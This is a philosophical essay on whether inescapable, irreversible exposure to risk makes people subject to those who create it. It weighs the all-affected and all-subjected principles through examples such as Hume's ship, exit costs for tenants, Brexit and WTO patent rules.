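# Does inescapable and irreversible exposure to a risk make people subject to those who create it?

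## Being affected by a decision and being subject to it

In democratic theory, a decision affects a person when it changes her interests or puts them at risk. She is subject to the decision, or ruled by whoever makes it, when that party has a claimed right or settled power to direct what she does or set the terms she lives under. The two often coincide, but either can occur without the other. The libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a woman who receives marriage proposals from four men. Her answer may change the course of all their lives, but she does not rule the men she turns down, and nobody thinks the five of them should vote on the matter. A person can also be subject to a law that hardly affects her. In *Who Should Decide?*, Laura Valentini (2024) explains that when she lived in Britain, the law of theft and its threat of punishment applied to her but made almost no difference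 to what she did, because she would never steal.

A harder case lies between these. Suppose someone exposes a person to a grave danger she cannot escape. Nobody orders her to do anything, but how her life goes now depends on what the other party decides. Whether such exposure can make her subject to that party matters in practice, because many theorists hold that a decision-making body owes a vote only to those subject to its decisions.

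### The boundary problem

The wider question of who should have a right to take part in which democratic decision is known as the boundary problem, a name that comes from a 1983 article by the political theorist Frederick Whelan. In 1970 the democratic theorist Robert Dahl had complained that the great philosophers of democracy almost totally neglected it. A fair count does not make a decision democratic if the wrong people voted, and it is often unclear who the right people are. Gustaf Arrhenius gives the example of the Good Friday Agreement on Northern Ireland in *The Democratic Boundary Problem Reconsidered* (2018). Voters in Northern Ireland and the Irish Republic decided on it by referendum, while the citizens of Great Britain were represented only by their government. An old-style unionist would have preferred a vote of the whole United Kingdom, and an Irish nationalist would have called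 that boundary arbitrary. The problem also arises in local votes. Only city residents could vote in Stockholm's referendum on congestion charges, and many people argued that commuters from the suburbs should have voted too.

A referendum cannot settle who may vote, because someone must first decide who may vote in that referendum, and so on indefinitely. Whelan concluded that democratic theory cannot settle disputes about boundaries by itself, and Dahl came to much the same view. Arrhenius disagrees, arguing that if democracy is only a method for reaching decisions, nobody should have expected it to determine its own membership; for that, we should look to the ideal that justifies using the method. If democracy is itself an ideal, for instance of a fair distribution of power, that ideal may well contain an answer.

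One popular answer, the all-affected principle, is that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it. The principle is most appealing when a border separates the people who decide from the people who bear the danger. For example, Sweden built its Barsebäck nuclear plant on the south coast, across the water from Copenhagen, and the whole city lay within 40 kilometres of the plant. The Swedish parliament controlled the choice of site, and the Danes had hardly any say in it. Arrhenius observes that the Danes would arguably have borne most of the burden of a serious accident.

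Much of what a large state does affects people abroad, so a principle that gave every affected person an equal vote would give almost everyone a vote on almost everything. Mark Warren (2024), in *Equity, Social Justice, and the All-Affected Principle*, therefore limits the principle to essential interests, meaning a person's interest in developing her capacities and in governing her own life together with others. The more a decision affects those interests, the stronger her claim to be included. Inclusion need not mean a vote, since people can also have influence through legal standing, protest or representation by an advocacy group. Warren also argues that the suitors should not vote on the marriage, because their vote would impose an essential life choice on the woman, which the principle is meant to prevent.

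This does rule out giving the suitors a vote on the marriage. It is less clear why they should not get some weaker form of influence on Warren's sliding scale, since one of them may have staked his whole future on the answer. Valentini offers a simpler explanation, which is that the interests of affected people often bear on *how* someone should decide, but much less often on *who* should decide. The woman ought to be considerate of the men's feelings, but the decision is hers.

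### Subjection as the ground of a vote

The main rival to the all-affected principle is the all-subjected principle, the principle that everyone subject to a decision, and nobody else, should have a say in it. Dahl, who had earlier put forward a version of the all-affected principle, wrote in 1989 that the electorate should include all adults subject to an association's binding collective decisions. The usual justification appeals to personal autonomy. David Miller explains in *Studies on the Democratic Boundary Problem* (2022), edited by Paul Bowman, that subjection brings a risk of domination, meaning exposure to another's unchecked power to interfere in one's choices, and that a voice and a vote give some protection against it.

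Theorists disagree about what makes people subject to a decision. Some say people are subject to a decision that binds them, meaning a law or command that is addressed to them and claims authority over them. Others say people are subject when someone coerces them by threatening a sanction unless they act in a certain way. Residents of an ordinary state are subject in both senses, because the state both issues the law and punishes those who break it. But people can be bound without being coerced, for instance when a state's law applies to them but its police cannot reach them.

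On either reading, people's claims depend on whether they are subject to a decision or merely affected by it. Those who are merely affected may demand due consideration of their interests, and sometimes a hearing, but under the all-subjected principle only subjects have a claim to vote. The decision to build the Barsebäck plant exposed the people of Copenhagen to a danger, but it did not require them to do anything or threaten them with a penalty. Under the all-subjected principle, that exposure gave them no claim to vote in Sweden, however close they lived. If someone could show that living beside a reactor one has no control over is itself a way of being ruled, the same principle would give them that claim.

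Supporters of the all-subjected principle often call it tidier than the all-affected principle because fewer people are subject to a decision than are affected by it. Arrhenius doubts this. Swedish law binds him to wear a seat belt in a car even if he never travels by car, because he could be prosecuted if he travelled without wearing one. By the same reasoning, South African law binds everyone on earth, since anyone who went there and broke it could be prosecuted too. Robert Goodin (2024), in *Proximity Principle, Adieu*, adds that states claim to bind foreigners who never leave home, for example by making it a crime to counterfeit the state's currency or plan acts of terrorism anywhere in the world.

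Miller replies that hypothetical threats of this sort are not the kind of subjection that gives anyone a claim to a vote. He points to the "life-shaping character" of living under a state, whose laws actually open some options to a person and close others. This reply keeps the electorate to a manageable size, but it makes the effect on a person's life part of the test of whether she is subject at all. A single law that she would never break then no longer seems enough to make her a subject, and it takes the whole body of law she lives under to do so.

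Miller does not think the all-subjected principle is complete, either. He thinks a resident should have the chance to take part in a residents' association that plants trees and repaints buildings, even though the association doesn't bind or coerce anybody. If he is right, people can sometimes have a claim to a say without being ruled, and someone who wants a voice for the people of Copenhagen could argue for it without claiming that Sweden rules them.

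### Whether the distinction holds up

Valentini asks the more basic question of why coercion should be special. Those who think coercion entitles people to a vote usually answer that it damages autonomy. It does so by making a person act as someone else wants in order to avoid a sanction. But a decision that merely affects her can also damage her autonomy by reducing her options, sometimes dramatically. If damage to autonomy is why the coerced deserve a vote, then people who have lost most of their options without any threat deserve one too. The argument for singling out coercion then becomes an argument that being affected entitles people to a vote, which, as the example of the suitors showed, it does not in general do.

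Imagine two farmers on the same river. The authorities forbid one to draw water and will fine her if she does. The other lives below a new dam that has dried up her stretch of the river. The first can still draw water and pay the fine, but the second has no water to draw. If all that matters is how much control each farmer still has over her own life, it is hard to see why the ban would be worse than the dam.

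A natural reply is that a demand for obedience makes someone a subject, however much autonomy each decision destroys. Whoever issues the ban tells a farmer what to do and expects her to obey, while the builders of the dam may not care what the farmer below it does. Valentini considers claims to authority separately, using the example of a schoolteacher who plainly claims authority over her pupils but does not owe them a vote on the exam. The example counts against the principle that all subjects deserve a vote. It does not undermine the distinction between subjects and others, because the teacher does rule her pupils in classroom matters, whether or not they have a vote.

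The collapse argument therefore gives only limited support for treating exposure to danger as a form of rule. Valentini concludes that no single principle can allocate votes, because the right allocation depends on the values at stake in each practice and on what is feasible. She does not conclude that people become subjects by losing their options. Arrhenius comes closer to merging the two ideas, since he proposes to treat the all-subjected principle as a version of the all-affected principle that counts only legal effects. Even then, one would have to say which other effects, if any, should count equally, and why.

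In another objection, the philosopher Vuko Andrić argues that the all-subjected principle picks out the wrong people, whether subjection means being bound by law or being coerced. He imagines a country, Bureaucracia, with a detailed traffic code. Its neighbour, Lazyland, saves itself the trouble of writing one by enacting a law that gives Bureaucracia's code legal force on Lazyland's roads. Bureaucracia is about to vote on a speed limit that the Lazylanders strongly oppose. The limit would bind them, so if being bound by law is enough for subjection, they should have a vote in Bureaucracia. Andrić finds this implausible, and most readers will probably agree, because the Bureaucracians are regulating their own traffic and the Lazylanders chose to copy them. He then adds an agreement under which Bureaucracian police patrol Lazyland's highways and fine speeding drivers, so that a foreign state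 now coerces the Lazylanders as well. He argues that they still have no claim to vote in Bureaucracia, because they brought the arrangement on themselves and can end it by repealing their law and cancelling the agreement.

By contrast, Andrić says, the Bureaucracians would be governing the Lazylanders if Bureaucracia declared its code valid in Lazyland and sent in its police uninvited. His verdicts seem right, but two things have changed between the cases. Bureaucracia now claims a right to govern its neighbour, and the Lazylanders can no longer end the arrangement by their own vote. We cannot tell from the cases which of these changes turns people who are bound and coerced into people who are ruled. If it is the claim to govern, exposing others to danger will seldom count as ruling them, because those who create dangers rarely claim a right to direct anybody. If it is the loss of any way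 out, exposure looks much more like rule.

Andrić has since defended the all-subjected principle in his chapter in Bowman's collection. He starts from the common idea that democracy is self-government. He argues that a group should be entitled to govern itself, and that to govern people is to bind or coerce them, so the group that makes a decision should consist of exactly those whom the decision binds or coerces. The argument is valid, but the Lazylanders' case had already cast doubt on the second premise, since Bureaucracia seemed to bind and coerce them without governing them.

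### The exposure thesis

According to the exposure thesis, exposing someone to a risk can make her a subject, as law and threats can. On this view, whoever exposes her to the risk rules her if she cannot escape it, nobody can undo it, and it decides her basic life prospects. She cannot escape if she can neither leave the relationship nor move out of reach of the decision without unbearable hardship. The risk cannot be undone if nobody can repair it or compensate for it at any realistic cost. Her basic life prospects are her chances of survival, health, livelihood and a life plan of her own. The risk must also come from somebody, so a person threatened by an asteroid would not be a subject even if all three conditions were met.

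The thesis is much narrower than the idea that everyone affected by a decision is subject to it. Nozick's suitors fall outside it, since they can court someone else. Its appeal comes from the thought behind Miller's reply to Goodin. If subjection matters because it shapes a life and threatens autonomy, then a danger that affects everything a person might plan could matter in the same way, and more than a traffic code does. Requiring the risk to be inescapable and irreversible also excludes the usual reasons for saying that someone is merely affected, which are that she can leave, or that a court may put things right afterwards if others can make good her loss. An objection to the thesis is that a person in danger may receive no instruction from anyone. Its defender therefore has to rely on the other half of the definition of a subject, the settled power to fix the terms on which someone lives,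 and explain why the power to endanger her is a power of that kind.

The exposure thesis says that a person is ruled if she has no exit from her exposure to a risk, nobody can undo that exposure, and it decides her basic life prospects. These conditions are together sufficient for rule, so anyone who meets all three is ruled, whatever else is true of her. The thesis does not say that any of them is necessary, which would mean that nobody is ruled without it. Neither sort of claim implies the other.

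They also have different counterexamples. The claim that the conditions are necessary fails if someone is ruled although one of them is absent. Arrhenius mentions someone who spends a fortnight in South Africa every year. If being bound by law is enough for being ruled, South Africa rules her for those two weeks, though she can leave at any time. A fine that a court later refunds with interest would be a counterexample to the claim that rule must be irreversible. The law against theft, as it applies to a resident who never steals, would be a counterexample to the claim that rule must decide anyone's basic life prospects. Someone who shares Miller's view of subjection may think some of these cases are too slight to count. But even if all of them succeed, they don't refute the exposure thesis, because it applies only to people who meet its conditions.

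A case refutes the thesis only if a person meets all three conditions and the creator of the risk does not rule her. If she could easily have moved away, or if someone could have compensated her in full, her case is no evidence against the thesis, however obvious it is that nobody ruled her. A case supports the thesis only if no law or command already makes the exposed person a subject of whoever exposes her. People who live beside a reactor that their own state has licensed may well meet all three conditions, but their state would rule them even without the reactor. The judgement that a person is ruled must also rest on whether somebody claims a right to direct her, or holds a settled power over the terms on which she lives. If it rested on the three conditions themselves, the thesis would be true by definition.

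## A passenger who cannot leave the ship: exit as a test of being ruled

In his 1748 essay *Of the Original Contract*, David Hume argued against the idea that people agree to be governed by staying in the country where they were born. He imagined a man who was carried onto a ship while asleep and would drown if he left. We would not say that this man freely accepts the authority of the ship's master by remaining on board. Hume thought we also could not seriously say that a poor peasant has a free choice to leave his country when he knows no foreign language and lives from day to day on small wages.

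The master rules the passenger because he gives orders and a crew carries them out, not because the passenger cannot leave. He would command the ship in much the same way in harbour, where anyone could leave. So although the passenger is both trapped and ruled, the ship is weaker evidence for the exposure thesis than it first appears. The ocean matters because it means the master's rule cannot be justified by saying that the passenger chose it.

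The option to exit can show that people consent to a power, limit how much the powerful can take from them, and make an unequal relationship less objectionable even if nobody leaves. Someone could accept any of these claims and reject the others. The exposure thesis needs the further claim that closing off exit helps make people who are exposed to a danger subject to those who create it.

### Consent by staying

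John Locke argued in his *Two Treatises of Government* (1689) that legitimate political authority rests on consent. Since few people had expressly agreed to obey their government, he held that anyone who uses any part of its territory agrees tacitly, even by lodging there for a week or travelling on the highway. A landowner who had consented only in this way could give up his land and leave, to join another commonwealth or found a new one in some empty place. Locke can treat the landowner's staying as agreement because the landowner is free to leave.

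Hume also argued that people can consent only to something they think depends on their choice, and that people born under an established government believe they owe it allegiance by birth. He doubted that emigrants could escape by settling an uninhabited region, because their prince would still claim them as subjects there. He thought the truest case of tacit consent was a foreigner who settles in a country already knowing its government and laws. Yet governments expect less allegiance from him than from people born there, who made no such choice.

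Hume also considered a prince who forbids his subjects to leave, as the ancient Muscovites did on pain of death. He thought the ban would take away their freedom to choose but not release them from their allegiance. The ban would not make them subjects either, because the prince already ruled them.

In *The Right to Emigrate*, Daniel Sharp (2023) argues that residence would not count as consent even under much more favorable conditions. Valid consent must be informed and voluntary, and the person must face a clear choice. Few residents know that anyone counts their residence as agreement. Even if a state paid for the move, emigration would still impose burdens that no payment could remove. Sharp also thinks that people have a moral right to stay where they are. If they do, it is hard to see how a state could fairly demand their obedience as a condition of staying.

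In *Political Liberalism* (1993), John Rawls compared the authority of states with that of churches. Where the law protects liberty of conscience, believers accept their church's authority freely, because they can leave the church without leaving their country. A right to emigrate does not make people's acceptance of a state's authority free in the same way, because leaving one's country usually means giving up the language, culture and society that have shaped one's life from the beginning. Rawls thought states could still have authority but had to justify it by reasons their citizens could reasonably accept.

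The same reasoning applies to dangers. A woman who lives beneath a factory chimney because she cannot afford to move has not agreed to breathe the smoke, and the owner cannot defend himself by pointing out that she stayed. But this doesn't mean that he rules her. People with no authority over us can harm us without our consent, and doing so usually doesn't make them our rulers.

### What it costs to leave

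In *A General Theory of Domination and Justice* (2010), the political theorist Frank Lovett argues that one party dominates another to the extent that the second depends on a relationship in which the first has arbitrary power over her. He measures her dependence by her exit cost, meaning everything she would expect to lose by leaving, allowing for the risk that things turn out badly.

Suppose a tenant pays a fair rent and could rent an equally good flat elsewhere for the same amount. Moving would cost her 5,000 in fees, a lost deposit and unpaid days off work, and she plans to stay for two more years. If her landlord raises the rent by 200 a month, she will pay an extra 4,800 over those two years, so staying is still cheaper than moving. If he raises it by 210, she will pay an extra 5,040, and moving is cheaper. He can therefore take nearly 5,000 from her before she has a financial reason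 to leave. Instead of paying more rent, she might do repairs that are his responsibility or keep quiet about the damp.

In general, let S be what the home is worth to her on fair terms, A what her best alternative is worth, and C the cost of moving there. If the landlord takes E, she stays as long as S − E is at least A − C, so the most he can take is S − A + C. When the two flats are equally good, S and A cancel and the limit is the moving cost of 5,000. If the other flat is worth 3,000 less to her, the limit rises to 8,000. A one-in-five chance of having to spend 4,000 on temporary lodgings would add another 800. If she has nowhere to go, A falls to whatever life on the street is worth to her, and the possibility of leaving no longer protects her, so only the law, her own means and the landlord's conscience limit what he takes.

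The tenant also gains if leaving becomes easier. A grant that covered her moving costs would reduce what the landlord could take from her, even if the lease stayed the same. The option to leave therefore benefits even tenants who never move, as long as the landlord knows they could.

Now suppose that a statute fixes her rent, forbids eviction and makes the landlord carry out repairs, and that a tribunal enforces it promptly. She still has nowhere else to go, so her exit cost is as high as before. According to the formula, she would still put up with almost anything before leaving, but the landlord has no way to make her put up with it, so his power over her has almost vanished. Lovett needs arbitrary power as a separate condition because the exit cost measures how far someone can press a power that he already has.

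Leaving can also serve as a threat. Sharp argues that workers who can credibly threaten to work elsewhere have more influence over their employer than workers in a company town, and that residents who can credibly threaten to emigrate have more influence over their state. The threat helps only if the other side would mind losing them, and a landlord with a long waiting list may not. Sharp accepts that the affluent can move more easily and could use this as leverage, although he notes that the rich do not usually flee when marginal tax rates rise. He suggests that states should help disadvantaged people with the costs of moving, visas, language courses and job training.

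A millionaire with homes in three countries can leave the country where he lives far more easily than his cleaner can, but the same tax law binds them both, and the same courts enforce it. How hard it is to leave affects how much the state could do to each of them without driving them out, but it doesn't decide who is subject to the law.

### Hierarchies that people can escape

Exit also has a moral role in the work of the philosopher Niko Kolodny. In *The Pecking Order* (2023), he argues that people have a claim not to stand below others in a social hierarchy. Such a hierarchy consists of inequalities in power, authority or "regard", meaning the respect and favourable treatment that people receive, as James Wilson explains in a 2024 review also titled *The Pecking Order*. Kolodny lists "tempering factors" that make these inequalities less objectionable, or not objectionable at all. One of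 them is "escapability". An inequality of power is less bad to the extent that the people under it can get away easily and without significant loss.

On Kolodny's account, the lack of a way out is not enough to make a hierarchy objectionable, because exit is only one factor among several. An inequality can also matter less if it is brief, holds only in a certain place, or covers only a narrow range of matters. A passenger on an aeroplane is even less able to leave than the man on Hume's ship, who could at least survive for a few minutes in the sea, and she must sit down when the flight attendant tells her to. Yet few people would object to the attendant's authority, which covers only matters such as seat belts and ends when the plane lands.

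Exit matters more in a different example, from a 2014 article by Kolodny, of a slave "contract" that the supposed slave could end whenever she liked. He found it unclear in what sense she would really be a slave. Taking away her option to leave seems to turn an unusual job into slavery, which is the kind of change the exposure thesis describes. But a master was already giving her orders while she could leave. She obeyed them then only as long as she chose to, and afterwards she had to obey. The example supports the view that lack of exit can complete a relation of rule when one side already directs the other, but it gives no reason to think that lack of exit can create one without such direction.

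Kolodny describes the state's power as superior, final and inescapable, and thinks its inescapability is part of what distinguishes political rule. In *What's Wrong with Social Hierarchy?* (2023), his review of Kolodny's book, Sharp objects that how inescapable a state is depends partly on how we design institutions. If states admitted more migrants, people could escape their particular rulers more easily. In his article on emigration, Sharp illustrates the point with an unequal marriage. The same marriage is much worse in a society that bans divorce and offers no help to those who leave than in one where divorce is easy and carries no stigma.

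Sharp leaves open which of two explanations of the difference is right. Perhaps the domineering partner has equal power in both societies, but the hierarchy is less rigid where divorce is possible. Or perhaps he has less power there, because his partner no longer needs to do what he wants. Both explanations assume that he has some power to begin with, and that exit affects either how bad that power is or how much of it he has.

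One objection is that emigrants only exchange one state for another. Kolodny has suggested that what matters may be whether people can escape state power as such, and nobody can. Sharp replies that being subject to a particular person is in one way worse than having to be subject to someone or other. If every member of a group had to be enslaved to somebody, each would still have a complaint against the person who enslaved her. States also differ in how badly they subordinate people, and an emigrant can escape the worst of them. The black American writer James Baldwin, for example, said that Turkey saved his life.

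Sharp uses another example to distinguish leaving a ruler from having room to move. If Canada justly annexed the United States and then banned emigration, Canadians could travel and settle across a far larger territory, but the ban would seem in one respect as bad as a ban in the smaller Canada. If that is right, a right of exit protects people's ability to get away from someone in particular, and it should not be measured only by the number of places they can go.

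These replies are persuasive as a defence of emigration, and they also count against using inescapability to identify a ruler. Everyone must live under some state, but that does not make a Canadian a subject of Denmark. To find out who rules her, we have to look at which state makes and enforces the laws where she lives.

Elena Icardi (2025), in *Relations of Inferiority and Structural Domination*, raises a similar problem about the labour market. She imagines an employer who offers an unemployed man a job with very low pay and terrible conditions. They have met only once, the employer cannot demand anything of him elsewhere, and in principle he can refuse. Icardi worries that Kolodny would have to say that these facts temper the inequality, even though the employer seems to be exploiting him.

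Kolodny could reply that "in principle" isn't good enough, because escape has to be possible without significant sacrifice, and a man who refuses the job may go hungry. That reply only partly succeeds, because refusing leaves the man as poor as he was before he met the employer. He can easily get away from this employer, but not from the need to work for somebody. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018, revised 2025) traces this complaint to the nineteenth-century labour movement, whose writers objected that workers without land or tools had to give themselves a master. Some theorists say that the structure of the economy itself dominates such workers. Others, including Lovett and Philip Pettit, say that only agents can dominate anyone, and that structures merely put them in a position to do it.

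Icardi objects more broadly that Kolodny cannot explain what is wrong with hierarchies in which nobody can identify a particular superior. Kolodny (2025), in *Individualism, Systematic Domination, and Democratic Representation*, answers that his account does cover them. In a caste society, no single person need be anyone's master, but each member of a higher caste is the superior of each member of a lower one. He is more sceptical about calling this domination, because it is hard to make sense of domination without a person, group or thing that dominates. He adds that if people were dominated whenever they were constrained by norms and practices they did not control, everyone would be dominated.

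### The weather and the powder room

Being unable to escape the weather does not make anyone subject to its rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same point about disease. Both can ruin a person's life, but they dominate her only metaphorically, because a complaint about domination is a complaint against other people. Kolodny remarks that a solitary hermit has no master, and the same would be true of a castaway who wanted to leave his island but could not.

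These cases, like the asteroid, fall outside the exposure thesis, but they show that being unable to leave does not by itself mean that someone is ruled. A defender of the thesis can accept this and say that an inescapable danger amounts to rule once another person is responsible for it.

We can test that reply by adding a second passenger, who smokes his pipe beside the gunpowder. The others cannot get away from him. An explosion would kill them, and nobody could undo it. They therefore meet all three conditions of the exposure thesis. But the smoker gives no orders and wants nothing from anybody, and the master can have him locked up as soon as someone reports him. It seems natural to say that he endangers the other passengers but doesn't rule them. A defender of the thesis might answer that they can escape the danger by appealing to the master. But suppose the master is asleep and a spark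 may fall before anyone can wake him. The danger is then inescapable, and the smoker still doesn't seem to rule anyone.

Now suppose the passenger barricades himself in the powder room with a lit match, and nobody can get him out. If he demands that the ship sail to Lisbon, he has taken command of it. Even if he demands nothing, the others will probably avoid annoying him. On Pettit's definition, he already dominates them, because he could interfere with their choices whenever he liked and nobody could stop him.

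The man in the powder room rules the ship and the careless smoker does not, because only the man in the powder room has secure control over the danger and can use it to get what he wants. The ocean cannot explain this difference, since it is the same in both versions, but it does affect how much the man in the powder room can get. If the ship carried enough lifeboats, the passengers could row away, and his threat would get him little more than the value of the ship. The landlord's power over the tenant likewise grew as her alternatives disappeared.

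### Brexit and the American presidency

So far, exit has seemed to matter mainly to the strength of a power that someone already has. Laura Valentini's *Who Should Decide?* describes a case in which exit does not even correspond to how strongly a person feels she should have had a vote. In 2016 Valentini, an Italian citizen living in Britain, could vote neither in the referendum on leaving the European Union nor in the American presidential election. Both exclusions troubled her, but the one from the referendum troubled her considerably more.

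Her reaction would be the wrong way round if people had a stronger claim to a vote on decisions that were harder to escape. She could escape Brexit by moving back to the continent, and she later moved to Germany. She doubted that anyone anywhere could escape the Trump presidency. She also thought the presidency had greater consequences, because of Trump's views on climate change and what she saw as his warlike tendencies.

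She offers two explanations for her reaction. The first is that letting everyone affected by an American election vote in it would be completely impractical in a world of separate states, whereas Britain could easily have let long-term residents from other EU countries vote in the referendum. If people only have duties they are able to fulfil, the United States did not wrong her by leaving her out. The second is that Britain changed the terms on which she had moved there. She had come trusting in the guarantees of EU citizenship, and the referendum allowed others to withdraw them without asking her.

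Feasibility is the weaker explanation. Britain could have included her, since it gave a vote to resident Irish and Commonwealth citizens. An Australian who had recently moved to London could vote, while an Italian who had lived there for many years could not. Even if a cheap and secure telephone vote let the whole world take part in American elections, many people would still think that an Italian in London had a stronger claim to vote on her own status in Britain than on the American presidency. If so, practical difficulty cannot be the main reason for the difference. Some of the resentment may also come from the different treatment of Australians and Italians, which has nothing to do with exit.

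The appeal to broken terms works better because it explains why Valentini did not mind being unable to vote in ordinary British elections. Those elections also affected her, but they did not threaten the understanding on which she had moved. She considers two replies. The first is that every EU member had always had the right to leave the Union, so nobody had changed the terms. The second is that long-term residents could have become British citizens. She answers the second by saying that many had not applied because they thought EU membership made their rights secure. She leaves the first open and admits that her explanation depends on how one reads an unwritten agreement.

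A defender of the exit test could begin by questioning how easily people could escape Brexit. Residents from other EU countries stood to lose their secure right to live in Britain. They could escape the decision by moving to Germany, but they would have to give up the life in Britain that they were trying to protect. A well-placed academic might be able to bear this, but a couple with a small business in Leeds and children at school there could lose nearly everything they had built up. Someone who treats the difficulty of leaving as a matter of degree can therefore say that Brexit was very hard to escape for many of the people who had no vote on it.

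This narrows the gap between the two cases but does not close it, because leaving was difficult for those affected by Brexit, whereas those affected by the presidency could not escape it at all. A better reply for the defender is that exit was never meant to settle who should have a vote. The difficulty of exit may show how heavily a power weighs on people, even if promises, expectations and fair treatment help decide who has the stronger complaint about exclusion. Valentini's comparison concerns a sense of unfairness, and she treats it as a provisional "data point", which disappointment might have distorted. The comparison is good evidence against ranking people's claims to a vote by how hard it is for them to leave, but much weaker evidence about who rules whom.

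But a US president's decisions about war and the climate reach people who cannot avoid them, and could be a matter of life and death for some of them. If the harm were also irreversible, the exposure thesis would make those people subjects of the United States even if no American law applied to them. Someone who doubts this could reply that one country's decisions rarely settle a foreigner's basic life prospects, because her own government, her neighbours and her own choices usually matter too.

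## World trade rules: control over basic life prospects

People do not choose the property laws, schools and job market they are born into, yet these do much to determine whether they end up rich or poor, and even what they come to want. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls called the "basic structure" of society the primary subject of justice because its effects are "so profound and pervasive, and present from birth". By "basic structure" he meant a society's main institutions taken together, including the constitution, property law, the organisation of the economy and the legal form of the family.

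Rawls's reason closely resembles the third condition of the exposure thesis, that the danger determines a person's basic life prospects. Living under the basic structure of a state is the standard example of having a ruler, but it does not show that profound effects alone make people subjects. A state's inheritance law shapes a child's prospects, but its courts and police also enforce that law against her. Rawls's reason concerns only the effects, and many things have profound effects from birth without ruling anyone. The philosopher G. A. Cohen objected that the reason did not even single out institutions, since individuals' choices can also greatly affect other people's chances in life.

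To find out whether the effects or the enforcement make her a subject, we can look at international trade, where some decisions shape the prospects of people who do not live under the decision-maker's laws.

### Effects, cooperation and coercion

Arash Abizadeh (2007), in *Cooperation, Pervasive Impact, and Coercion*, finds three accounts of the basic structure in Rawls. It may consist of the institutions that set the terms on which people cooperate, those that profoundly affect people's life chances, or those that coerce people. Abizadeh asks whether people in different countries can have claims of distributive justice against each other, meaning claims about how much each has compared with the others. His distinction also helps with the question of who rules whom, because the three accounts pick out different groups of people.

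On the cooperation account, institutions matter because they keep bargaining fair. Rawls argued against Nozick that many separate, honest exchanges can add up over time to a society in which people no longer bargain on fair terms, and that only institutions can correct this. Some of his followers infer that countries without a shared basic structure have no duties of distributive justice to each other. Abizadeh thinks they have this backwards, since on this account the basic structure is a means of making people's dealings fair. People who trade without common institutions may therefore have a claim to them, just as residents of a town that has fires but no fire brigade may have a claim to one.

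This account leaves out those who bear the effects of an arrangement without taking part in it. Abizadeh imagines two societies that have no trade, travel or other contact, and so do not cooperate, but one ruins lives in the other by polluting its air and poisoning its lakes. Anyone who thinks this gives the victims a claim of distributive justice has to adopt the second account, on which such claims extend to everyone who is profoundly affected. Abizadeh thinks that such effects plainly cross borders in the modern world. Rawls later suggested that a poor country's prospects depend mostly on its own political culture, but Abizadeh objects that foreign powers and international institutions help to shape that culture.

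Even so, the pollution does not make one society the ruler of the other. The polluters may owe their victims a great deal, but they have not given them any orders and may not know they exist.

The third account is about coercion. Michael Blake, its best-known defender along with Thomas Nagel, holds that state coercion is always an affront to autonomy. A state therefore has to justify it to each person it coerces, and Blake thinks it can do so only if it gives weight to how much poorer she is than others under the same law. He denies that states owe this to foreigners, whom in his view they do not coerce in the relevant way. Abizadeh answers that border guards coerce foreigners all the time, and that people who sell everything they own and risk their lives to get past the guards suffer more than a minor inconvenience. He adds that Blake's argument shows only that coercion is sufficient to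 create a claim to distributive justice, while Blake's conclusion about foreigners requires it to be necessary.

A migrant at a border fence and a villager beside a poisoned lake both depend on what a foreign society does, but a guard orders the migrant to stop and will force her to. She is therefore subject to the foreign state in a way that the villager is not, although the villager may have more to lose. This fits Abizadeh's 2008 argument that would-be migrants should have a say in border policy, which based their claim on coercion.

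### In whose name the rules apply

The World Trade Organization (WTO) is a harder case than either of these. Unlike the polluters, it administers rules, but it has no guards to enforce them. Its member governments negotiate agreements on tariffs, subsidies, patents and much else. If a member breaks an agreement and will not change course, the WTO can authorise the governments harmed to raise tariffs against that member.

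These agreements can greatly affect people's lives. India's Patents Act of 1970 allowed patents on methods of making medicines but not on the medicines themselves, so Indian firms could sell cheap copies of drugs patented elsewhere. The WTO's agreement on intellectual property required India to allow patents on medicines too, which it did in 2005. An Indian firm that copies a newly patented drug can now be sued in an Indian court, and a patient who needs the drug may have to pay much more for it.

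Nagel (2005), in *The Problem of Global Justice*, denies that trade bodies owe people the kind of equality a state owes its citizens. He thinks such demanding duties arise only if someone coercively imposes a system of rules on people and does so in their name, so that they count as its "putative joint authors". A citizen meets both conditions, because her state presents its laws as hers and expects her to uphold them. A foreigner whom the state turns away at the border meets only the first. "Since no acceptance is demanded of them," Nagel writes, "no justification is required." Trade bodies don't meet the second condition either, because governments bargain over the rules and nobody enacts them in the name of the world's population.

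A. J. Julius objected that this test rewards rulers who do not bother to justify themselves. A government that claims to act for the people it coerces takes on heavy duties towards them, and it can shed those duties by dropping the claim and relying on force. Abizadeh takes up the objection and adds that, under the test, the closer a tyrant's rule came to slavery, the less anyone could criticise it as unjust. Nagel had already considered colonies and argued that colonial rulers do in a sense act in the name of the colonised, because they expect colonised people to uphold colonial law and mean that law to serve those people's interests. Abizadeh replies that even a generous reading of the test must exclude some cases of pure coercion, or the second condition would add nothing to the first.

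Nagel's defenders can say that the test does cover real tyrants, because they nearly always claim a right to obedience. That may be true, and it would make the objection less damaging in practice, but the test would still not cover people whose master claims no such right.

The objection matters even more for the question of who is a subject. A slave has a ruler even if nobody claims to act on her behalf, so it is possible to rule people without acting in their name. Nagel doesn't deny this, since he treats subjection to coercive rules as a separate condition. Someone could therefore agree with him that the WTO owes nobody equality and still think that people live under its rule. Moellendorf (2005), in *The World Trade Organization and Egalitarian Justice*, argues that egalitarian principles apply to international trade and give us reasons to object to some of the WTO's policies. He could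 be right even if the WTO rules nobody, because trade rules could still be unjust. By contrast, Suttle, in *Equality in Global Commerce*, draws on coercion-based theories of justice and applies the result to WTO law.

### Whether governments can refuse

Joshua Cohen and Charles Sabel (2006), in *Extra rempublicam nulla justitia?*, challenge Nagel on different grounds. They distinguish strong from weak statism. Strong statists think that people who do not share a state owe each other only humanitarian help, while weak statists think such people may owe each other more than that but less than the equality owed among fellow citizens. Such intermediate duties seem likely to arise in the trade order, because its rules shape people's prospects and leaving it is hardly a real option for most governments.

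WTO rules let any member leave on six months' notice. But a small country that depends on clothing exports would lose its protection against higher tariffs in all its main markets at once, unless it had separate treaties with them. Leaving would therefore be very damaging, which limits how hard the country can bargain with the large economies.

The difficulty of leaving the WTO also affects who directs the people inside a member country. WTO agreements bind governments, and only national laws bind anyone else. If a government could easily refuse an agreement, its parliament would be the real author of the law, and the WTO would be little more than a forum for negotiation. If it cannot refuse, its parliament begins to resemble a sergeant passing on a general's order, and it becomes natural to say that whoever dictated the agreement rules the people who must obey the law. India falls somewhere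 between the two. It had to grant patents on medicines, but its parliament used the discretion the agreement left to exclude minor variations on known drugs. A smaller and poorer country might have found it harder to defend such an exception.

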